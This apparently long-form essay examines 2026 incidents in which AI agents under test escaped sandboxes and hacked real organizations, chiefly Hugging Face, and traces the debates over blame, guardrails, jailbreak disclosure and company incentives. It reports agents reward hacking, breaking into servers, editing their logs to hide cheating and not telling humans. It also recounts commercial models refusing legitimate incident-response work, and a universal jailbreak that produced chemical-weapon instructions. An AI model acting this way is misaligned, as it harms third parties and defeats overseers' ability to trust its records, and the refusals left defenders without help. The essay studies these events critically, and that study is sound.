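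The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident on August 4. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it then did in all its hacking tests, and asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

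Less is public about the other two companies. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Did the models go rogue?

People who worry about losing control of AI focused on how the models behaved. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that "the model chose to do this" just to cheat on a benchmark, and that a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's hacking abilities, read OpenAI's statement as an admission that its model "tried really hard to hack out of its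 sandbox".

OpenAI had told the models to hack in its hacking tests, but that does not explain the earliest episode in its report, which had nothing to do with such a test. On May 8, an agent was supposed to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it could not reach them because of a mistake by OpenAI. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into an internal server to get online. It failed, but the attempt showed that a tendency to attack obstacles was already present in office work.

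OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the task's designers never intended. In its report, OpenAI calls this a common problem and acknowledges that the persistence that makes a model useful on long tasks can also make misalignment worse.

OpenAI brought in two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. According to Platformer's account of METR's report, a search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a human about the hacking or other bad behavior, but none did. Agents also repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their actions to make it seem they had found an answer honestly, though most of these attempts failed. The attempts are the best evidence that something was wrong with the models as well as the sandbox, because a weak sandbox can explain why an agent got out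 but not why it tried to falsify its logs.

Some of the language used to describe the escapes was silly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a viral essay, described the groups of agents as three successive secret "civilizations" whose members became giddy with excitement and died trying. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, replied that agents feel nothing and cannot die, and that such talk distracts people from OpenAI's lax sandboxing. Marcus (2026) reprinted Seth's reply and agreed with it in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

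Seth and Marcus are right about the giddiness, but both also say that agents simply do what their programming tells them. That is true of all software, so it doesn't explain the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The company trained models to pursue goals persistently and gave them a goal, and the models carried out a break-in that the company says it didn't want. Like a chess program, an agent can do something its programmers never thought of without having feelings.

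### The case against OpenAI

Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who had asked for Mythos's missing figures, thought that the headlines about rogue machines were misleading and that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She told an interviewer, in remarks published by the AI Now Institute, that talk of autonomy suited OpenAI because it absolved the company while making its models seem unstoppable, "when they just didn't do the basics".

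Gebru was angrier about the announcement, which presented the two companies as partners in dealing with an incident. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes her calling it "a masterclass in branding and marketing". In her view, Hugging Face had caught OpenAI breaking into its systems. She would have expected a person to go to prison, but the press was discussing rogue models. Bender has for years made the same complaint about language that treats software as the actor.

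Zitron (2026) makes a similar objection in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, which attacks Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone. Zitron complains that Coxon talks about the Hugging Face attack as though it were the work of an unstoppable force and nobody was responsible, when he should be talking about badly programmed software on large companies' computers. He also repeats the old charge that such warnings distract from present harms, complaining that Coxon had nothing to say about people whom chatbots had allegedly encouraged to kill themselves.

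Nguyen and colleagues apply the complaint to the inquiries that several US authorities have opened into the incident. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did may end up building the company's defense. They want investigators to begin with the people who set the goals, loosened the rules and decided to continue. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", by which they mean ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held to account.

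OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports them. The decision to restart the tests on July 7 is particularly hard to defend, because staff had found that agents had taken control of a server and had spent two days making only partial repairs. The agents were back on the internet the next day. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. Marcus wanted OpenAI's management replaced. He called the episode exactly the nightmare he had been warning about, although in April he had found Mythos much less frightening than the headlines suggested. The two views are consistent, because his distrust of AI companies has long been stronger than his fear of the technology.

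Skeptics and safety advocates both made this argument. Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter that Gebru and Bender had criticized. He compared OpenAI to a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighborhood. He said people would demand transparency, accountability and better protection against the next spill, rather than marvel at the chemistry.

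### Was it exaggerated?

The crudest version of this claim is that OpenAI staged the attack to advertise its models. Willison found the word "marketing" 81 times in one online discussion of the incident. He told people who believed this to pull their heads out of the sand, because Hugging Face would have had to take part in the conspiracy. The dates also count against the claim, since Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it publicly five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI would also be unlikely to choose a stunt that exposed it to prosecution.

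Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security, who had written with Marcus about the dangers of coding agents, made a more careful case. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) calls the reaction "more hysterics than reality" but says he is not alleging a stunt. He thought OpenAI's first statement read like an advertisement for a feature and that its lack of detail invited suspicion.

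Hamiel also gave reasons to doubt that criminals would soon do the same. OpenAI said that the models had used a substantial amount of computing, and Hamiel assumed that the cost was astronomical. Criminals have limited budgets and often have cheaper ways to break in. The attack also gave defenders plenty to notice, since Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events.

These are good reasons to think the attack would be a poor model for a criminal business. They are less reassuring about accidents, because an AI company pays for the computing anyway and may not check the bill for signs of a break-in. Noise also helps only if someone responds to it, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI's staff received alerts in June and early July but let the tests continue.

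Epoch AI's evidence partly supports those who urged calm. The attack involved at least three previously unknown flaws, but independent tests had already shown that the best models could find and exploit such flaws. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the UK institute's simulated company network. The incident was therefore not a sudden jump in ability. Epoch AI concluded, less reassuringly, that people should have expected models to be capable of such an attack.

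In October, the journalist Eoin Higgins was still arguing that the press had uncritically accepted the industry's story. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says later reporting had shown that the agents were improperly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, rather than "cheating" or "hacking". But the agents got into private systems without permission and copied private code while looking for the answers to a test. "Hacking" and "cheating" are the ordinary words for that, even if the agents were poorly restricted. His warning about the industry's story applies better to Patel's civilizations than to the event itself.

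### Blaming the model and the company

The agents could reach Hugging Face only because they tried to get out and OpenAI failed to stop them. Even with the weak sandbox, nobody would have been harmed if the agents had given up on tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI could also have prevented the harm to Hugging Face by ending the tests in June, despite the agents' persistence. Schneier wrote in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that with the safety filters off, nothing prevented the models from trying to break out. Containment therefore depended on the sandbox and the people watching it.

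Anthropic's account of its own incidents moved toward this view over the summer. In July the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", in a passage that Forkast quotes. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

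According to the September assessment, the reason for the change was that the models had come across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly. The misconfiguration let them reach real companies, and the false instructions explain why they might start attacking them. A human tester told that everything was a simulation might have started too, but most testers would stop once they saw signs that the systems belonged to real people, whereas the models explained such signs away. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

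The British incident separates the two causes more clearly because nothing was misconfigured. Mythos 5 had internet access and no hacking filters in the test, yet it took unsanctioned actions in only about a fifth of the runs. The access made harm possible, but whether harm occurred depended on what the model did. The institute had also chosen to allow the access. It is a government body with no product to sell, so a rush to market can't be the only reason that testers take such risks.

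Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, argued in *A big week for AI denialism* that the attack demonstrated both that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that they don't fully control them. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Khlaaf and Nguyen and colleagues could object that, whatever the logic, talk of misaligned models will help OpenAI's lawyers. It might, but a company can also benefit from the opposite explanation. Anthropic's first statement blamed a misconfiguration, which protects the model's reputation. Evidence of misalignment also doesn't have to help the defense. By May 26, an OpenAI team had seen agents passing notes and getting onto the internet against the rules. The more clearly the models had shown these tendencies, the less excuse the company had for continuing to run them with weak supervision.

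In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) try to bring the two sides together. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply thirty-year-old security practices. They think that as agents become more capable, controlling them will require new research, tools that companies can actually use, and managers who insist on using them.

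They also admit some mistakes. In 2025 they argued that AI's dangers arise when people use a system, not when a lab develops it. But the model that did most of the hacking was a prototype in an internal test, and they now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

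They think the escapes support another of their predictions, that dangerous behavior would become visible while it was still fairly harmless, giving people time to respond. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks and did little serious damage, and the public reaction was fierce. The prediction is right, but OpenAI's staff had several warnings between May and July and still didn't stop the tests. Early warnings are therefore much less useful than the argument implies unless someone has the authority and the will to act on them.

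Skeptics and safety researchers still disagree about alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many safety researchers see the incidents as a crisis for alignment and expect it to become harder as agents learn to conceal their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put extra money into control, meaning measures that limit what an agent can do whatever its tendencies. OpenAI reported that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe, which gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support. The attempts to edit logs support the safety researchers, since control depends on records that people can trust.

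### The investigators whom guardrails turned away

Guardrails hindered the investigation of the attack, which OpenAI's models had carried out with their own guardrails off. Hugging Face's investigators first tried using leading commercial models to reconstruct what the attacker had done, which meant submitting large numbers of the attacker's real commands. The providers' filters blocked the requests because, Hugging Face wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

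The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers so they did not have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive material to another company. The model did in hours what would usually have taken days.

Moussouris had made much the same complaint about Fable 5 a few weeks earlier, and now people with very different opinions of AI agreed with her. Willison, who takes the models' abilities seriously, was infuriated that the victim of an OpenAI attack could not get help from OpenAI's models. He said Fable 5 had refused even to proofread his article and had passed him to a weaker model. Hamiel, who thought people were overrating the attack, compared guardrails to wrapping paper, which stops only people who follow the rules. Ella Markianos, writing in the same issue of Platformer as Newton, thought the incident gave some real support to the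 case for open models.

Newton and Willison partly blamed the US government, whose pressure had led companies to restrict what their models would do in security work. Nvidia used the episode to launch an alliance of more than 40 organizations to share open security tools, though Newton saw this mostly as lobbying.

The incident doesn't prove that guardrails do more harm than good. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in promoting open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Markianos pointed out that a company can suspend a customer who uses its model for an attack, but nobody can do that to someone running a downloaded copy.

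Reading an attacker's logs also takes less ability than carrying out the attack. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. That was good enough to read the logs, but Epoch AI did not think open-weight models could yet carry out a comparable attack. Filters on the strongest models may therefore still deny criminals abilities they can't get from open-weight models. If so, companies could let defenders submit logs and ask what happened without also letting everyone build new attacks. They would have to accept that some of the people asking will be the attackers.

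### Which remedies did both sides want?

The first demand was for information. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report in late August and promised better containment, closer monitoring, more work on alignment and a stronger process for responding to incidents.

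Others did not want to rely on promises. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (July 29, 2026) warns against letting companies run such tests without enforceable standards for containment, independent oversight and accountability. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote from the safety side in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He welcomed a proposal that would make developers publish their arguments that a system is safe, report critical incidents and submit to audits. He said he had heard less grumbling than usual from "our side" that it was too weak.

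The table compares what people asked for after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Remedy | Critics outside the safety field | Safety side | Did both name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better containment of tests | Khlaaf, Seth, Hamiel, Public Citizen | Chaudhry | Yes |
| Disclosure of incidents | Hamiel | Chaudhry, Alexander | Yes |
| Outside inspection | Public Citizen | Alexander | Yes |
| Accountability for the company | Gebru, Marcus, Nguyen and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan | Chaudhry | Yes, but only the critics spelled out legal liability |
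| More work on alignment | Kapoor and Narayanan prefer control | Many safety researchers | No |
| Fewer guardrails for defenders | Hamiel | Not a common demand | No |

Containment is the easiest measure to agree on because it works whether the danger comes from the model's tendencies or the company's negligence. People who think agents are only software and people who fear a takeover can both ask why 1,200 agents shared a server.

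The two sides agree on disclosure, but that leaves open what counts as an incident. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack within a day of connecting it to its models. But it had said nothing publicly about the events of May, June and early July, when agents had misbehaved without hurting anyone outside the company. Nguyen and colleagues write that at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI have since come to light. A duty to report only actual break-ins would not have alerted the public before the attack on Hugging Face.

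The two sides want to inspect different things. METR and Redwood read the transcripts to find out how the agents had behaved, and METR's report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. Nguyen and colleagues point to that omission because they think the important evidence is what managers knew and why they let the tests continue. To find that out, an inspector would need the staff's emails, which OpenAI has less reason to volunteer than the agents' transcripts.

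## Do they agree that company incentives weaken security?

Most of what the public knows about a model's security comes from the company that sells the model. Critics in both groups say AI companies abuse that position. Safety researchers complain mainly that companies understate the flaws in their guardrails, while skeptics complain mainly that companies overstate how powerful their models are. The two complaints are compatible, since a company can do both at once.

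### One launch, two exaggerations

Suppose a company called Northgate launches a model that can hack. In testing, the model took over a practice network in 1 of 20 attempts. Northgate's announcement describes the successful attempt in detail, and newspapers conclude that the model can break into banks. Northgate also paid outside testers to attack the guardrails, and one of them found a jailbreak that works on four in ten harmful requests. Her contract forbids her to mention it. Northgate's staff rate the jailbreak as moderate, and Northgate writes in its safety report that testers found no critical jailbreak.

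Everything Northgate published is true, but its announcement will lead investors to think the model can do more than it can, and its safety report will lead regulators to underestimate how easily a stranger can misuse it.

The two exaggerations partly offset each other. If the model usually fails to take over even a practice network, a criminal who jailbreaks it gains less than the announcement implies. People who think models are weak have less reason to fear that a jailbreak will cause a catastrophe. But scams and sexual deepfakes don't require an exceptional model, so ethics scholars can worry about poor guardrails whether or not they believe the announcement.

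### Trying to report a jailbreak

The best evidence that companies understate flaws is how they treat the people who find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that most leading developers offered no proper way to report a jailbreak. The programs that did exist usually required the finder to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract promising secrecy. The table shows their findings.

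| Company | Way to report a jailbreak | Terms or drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking | Program for Fable 5, open to anyone | No NDA and no payment; finders may publish once they agree on timing |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Reward program for accepted applicants | NDA covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Reward program for accepted applicants | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
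| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No place to explain the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No reply guaranteed |
| Meta | None in its program for reporting security flaws | The program excludes jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper had used the email address in October 2025 to send xAI a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the results, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

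Some secrecy is sensible, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it. Software companies have long asked people who find flaws to wait a few months before publishing them, under what is called an embargo. The AI companies' NDAs have no such end date. They also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Moussouris, who helped establish the embargo system, asks why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

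Companies also decide how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. They like to announce that a model withstood outside attackers, so admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has contacts that most researchers lack. He says companies still dispute its severity ratings, decide for themselves when to fix problems and don't guarantee any action.

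Fear of lawsuits may add to the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that if a company documents its model's risks, the record could later help someone prove negligence. Leaving an email unanswered creates less of a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, but backed away from the bill after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed it from the start.

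This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. An overworked safety team would also leave emails unanswered. Google instead says that jailbreaks don't suit this kind of program because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

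Anthropic's two programs are more revealing because the same company treats people who find hacking jailbreaks much better than people who find jailbreaks for biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the hacking program after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5, when it badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. A more innocent explanation is that a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons could do more damage, but that wouldn't justify keeping a jailbreak secret after Anthropic has fixed it.

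### The advantage of not finding out

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies have good reason to test their guardrails thoroughly, because a company that finds a weakness can repair it and avoid bad press. They were more worried about misuse that no guardrail can stop, such as phishing.

A company can be better off not testing how useful its own model is for hacking. If it builds the best hacking system it can from the model and the system works, but it has no way to prevent criminals from doing the same, it must either cancel the product or admit that it is knowingly selling something useful for crime. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized an OpenAI study of whether a model gave people more information about biological threats than the internet did. They liked the comparison with the internet, but thought the real question was whether AI could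 help someone obtain a laboratory, materials and equipment, which the study didn't test.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt most talk of AI catastrophe, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work to prevent it, separately concluded that companies can benefit from knowing less about their models' dangers. Both pairs want outsiders to do more of the checking. They disagree about jailbreaks, where Narayanan and Kapoor thought companies' incentives were reasonably good. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience two years later suggests that this was too optimistic, at least when someone outside the company finds the jailbreak.

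AI companies have sometimes looked hard for dangerous abilities in their models, which also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In 2026, OpenAI turned off its filters to learn how well its models could hack, and Anthropic published some of the attacks that Mythos had devised. Skeptics could reply that hacking ability is now something companies boast about, while safety researchers could reply that the companies have promised to run such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about everyday misuse, since showing that a model writes excellent scam emails doesn't attract investors.

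Researchers who work closely with the companies have doubts too. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI is the lead author of a paper on AI speeding up its own development, written with OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others. At a briefing the day after it appeared, he said of the companies, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports Chan's concern that companies often run their newest models internally without the usual safeguards. If so, the tests they publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model. Chan thought running models this way might have contributed to some of the recent escapes, but didn't name one.

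A skeptical essay on Cal Newport's website, *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also blames haste for the Hugging Face attack. It compares OpenAI's test to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one would win a navigation challenge before crashing. The essay mentions OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public as a possible motive, but it mainly argues that the company was careless because it believed its own hype and saw the hacking test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Safety researchers who worry about a race between companies would mostly agree with that explanation, but they wouldn't call the prospect of superintelligence hype.

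### Safetywashing and ethics washing

Companies can also exaggerate their safety without hiding anything, by reporting progress on a test that doesn't measure safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues, described this problem. The criticism came from inside the safety field and applied to many of the field's own benchmarks.

The researchers gave each of dozens of models a general capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely. For example, models that know more tend to do better on a popular test of truthfulness, so a company that makes its model larger will probably get a better truthfulness score without working on honesty. If it then advertises the higher score as progress on safety, it is safetywashing.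 The researchers wanted the field to focus on measures that don't rise automatically with capability.

Resistance to jailbreaks passes this test fairly well, because the UK AI Security Institute found that it was largely unrelated to capability. A company that reports better resistance has therefore probably done more than train a more capable model, though it may still have chosen easy attacks for its tests.

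Ethics scholars have an older term, "ethics washing", for using principles, advisory boards and ethics teams to avoid binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it in 2019 to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which he belonged to, after the group dropped a list of uses that Europe should never permit. Many critics saw Google's dispute with Gebru over the parrots paper as another case, since she co-led the company's ethics team.

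Safetywashing and ethics washing are different accusations. A company can safetywash in good faith, because its score really has improved, and a better benchmark would correct the mistake. People who accuse a company of ethics washing usually mean that it wants credit for restraint while staying free to do as it likes. A better benchmark wouldn't fix that, which is one reason ethics scholars tend to ask for laws, while safety researchers often ask first for better tests.

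### Are the warnings marketing?

Skeptics think that companies' warnings about their own products are often sales talk. When the journalist Gil Duran introduced a podcast interview with Gebru, he asked more broadly whether the story of a superintelligence that will save or destroy humanity is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power (Duran, 2026, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*).

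Bender and Hanna make one version of this argument when they say that warnings about AI also advertise it. Another version concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry benefits from the rules meant to restrain it by bending them to its own advantage. If the government lets only companies with large safety departments build advanced models, Anthropic and OpenAI can comply easily, but a university or a small competitor may have to give up.

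The safety side's fullest reply came in October, when Alexander (2026) called these stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also thinks such a plot would be very stupid.

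The Fable 5 affair gives some support to his last point, since the government blocked the two best models of a company known for such warnings. Zitron suspects that a nonprofit or a public relations firm was behind the publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but even he says that the story "got a little out of hand" and left many people really scared of AI. It isn't obvious that AI companies benefit when voters are frightened.

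Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear of extinction to sell software, but it is much weaker evidence of how they use that fear. An executive can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still mention it at a moment that suits the company, and favor the regulations that will hurt competitors most. Researchers without company ties may share the executive's fear but not support the same regulations.

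### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive provided a good test of these suspicions on September 12, 2026, a few days after Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

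He wanted every leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its competitors did, but the other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

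Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety requirements, and it made the same promise to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. But Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

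Rivals would be unlikely to welcome a plan that helped only Anthropic. But their agreement with the essay doesn't rule out a plan that helps all the established companies at the expense of newcomers, and agreeing required little of them.

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes the most careful argument that the plan was self-serving. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says and calls the three proposals "potentially good ideas", but argues that Amodei's concern for safety gives way to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market, and Karpf says Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also says that Amodei only asks for rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as making its competitors adopt tests that it already runs.

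Karpf's best evidence concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work beside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply for jobs there. This reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

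Amodei suggested METR, the nonprofit that had studied the Hugging Face agents, as the evaluator. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has over it. Karpf would rather have the government enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm.

Others read the essay as commercial strategy. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model might not be the best sales pitch. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That sentence is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because an honest reformer would probably have written it too, since no company would be persuaded by a plan that required it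 to ruin itself.

The promise about evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the call to slow down, because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else. It also addresses the charge that companies conceal flaws. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) focused on Amodei's admission that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades AI companies on what they disclose, had been making this criticism since January.

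The skeptics and Amodei agree about the problem with evaluators but disagree about who should have the power to solve it. Karpf's prediction will prove too pessimistic if METR publishes something that embarrasses Anthropic and keeps its desks there.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The first bad sign came on October 1, about two weeks after news of OpenAI's promise to let outside evaluators in. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

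In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees on October 8, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to work and speak as they had before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of their account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

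OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A researcher could break a confidentiality policy while trying in good faith to help an outside investigator, and a company could enforce that policy without meaning to punish anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here, because only OpenAI and the three researchers know what was sent to whom. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details private, but it is asking people to accept its account of a dispute about how much outsiders should know without the details they would need to check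 it.

Whatever the three did, their dismissal supports Karpf's worry about evaluators whose access depends on the company. Evaluators learn a great deal from talking with staff, who will say less if they think they might be fired for it. The case also resembles Gebru's departure from Google and gives safety researchers the kind of grievance against an employer that ethics scholars have had since 2020.

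### Who pays the critics?

Some groups outside the companies also have a financial interest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that much of the evidence for biological risks from language models had, until recently, come from groups funded by a few organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors often prioritize AI risk. They also noted that members of a US House committee had complained about how little the government was disclosing about its plans to fund outside evaluations. They still wanted outsiders to test models, but didn't think that being outside a company was enough to make someone impartial.

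Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has for years been the largest funder of AI safety work. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. This is the best reason to suspect that parts of the safety field will be lenient with the company, although Gleave and Barton-Cooper have made some of the harshest criticisms of Anthropic's NDA.

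After Coxon resigned, people who have little in common with the skeptics made the same complaint about money. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group critical of AI companies, collected more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked people who warn about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that many came from accounts tied to the AI industry, the White House and political groups that oppose regulation, including some funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The posters accused safety groups of running a paid campaign for big AI companies or the political left. Johnston grants that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism, but thinks the accusation applies equally to the people making it.

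His evidence shows who was loudest, but not that they were working together. He searched for keywords associated with these attacks, and people with similar interests often repeat the same argument without anyone organizing them. Some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. The attackers' aims are easier to establish. Many wanted less regulation, whereas Gebru and Karpf want companies to face more. Investors in AI companies may therefore repeat a skeptic's claim that safety warnings serve those companies.

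Skeptics and ethics scholars need money as well. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million, mostly from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Zitron sells a newsletter for $70 a year, and his subscribers would presumably be disappointed if he concluded that there was no AI bubble. His income gives him a reason to keep finding problems with AI companies' finances, just as a safety group's grants give it a reason to keep finding dangers. Both kinds of work need checking, but Zitron's sums, which rely largely on published figures, are easier to check than a jailbreak whose finder has signed a contract not to discuss it.

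## Does distrust decide whose findings get cited?

Someone who thinks a research group is a front for the AI industry has a reason to ignore its findings. If many people reason this way, good evidence about model security may never reach those who could use it. Two large studies found that AI ethics scholars and AI safety researchers mostly write papers separately and seldom discuss one another's work. Neither study shows why, and neither covers skeptics such as Marcus and Zitron, who make their case mostly outside academic papers.

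### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who had written papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, most of them general conferences on machine learning or language, for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used an AI model to remove papers that contained the terms but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

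Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it used terms only from the safety list, pure ethics if it used terms only from the ethics list, and mixed if it used terms from both. They classified each author by applying the same rule to all of that author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

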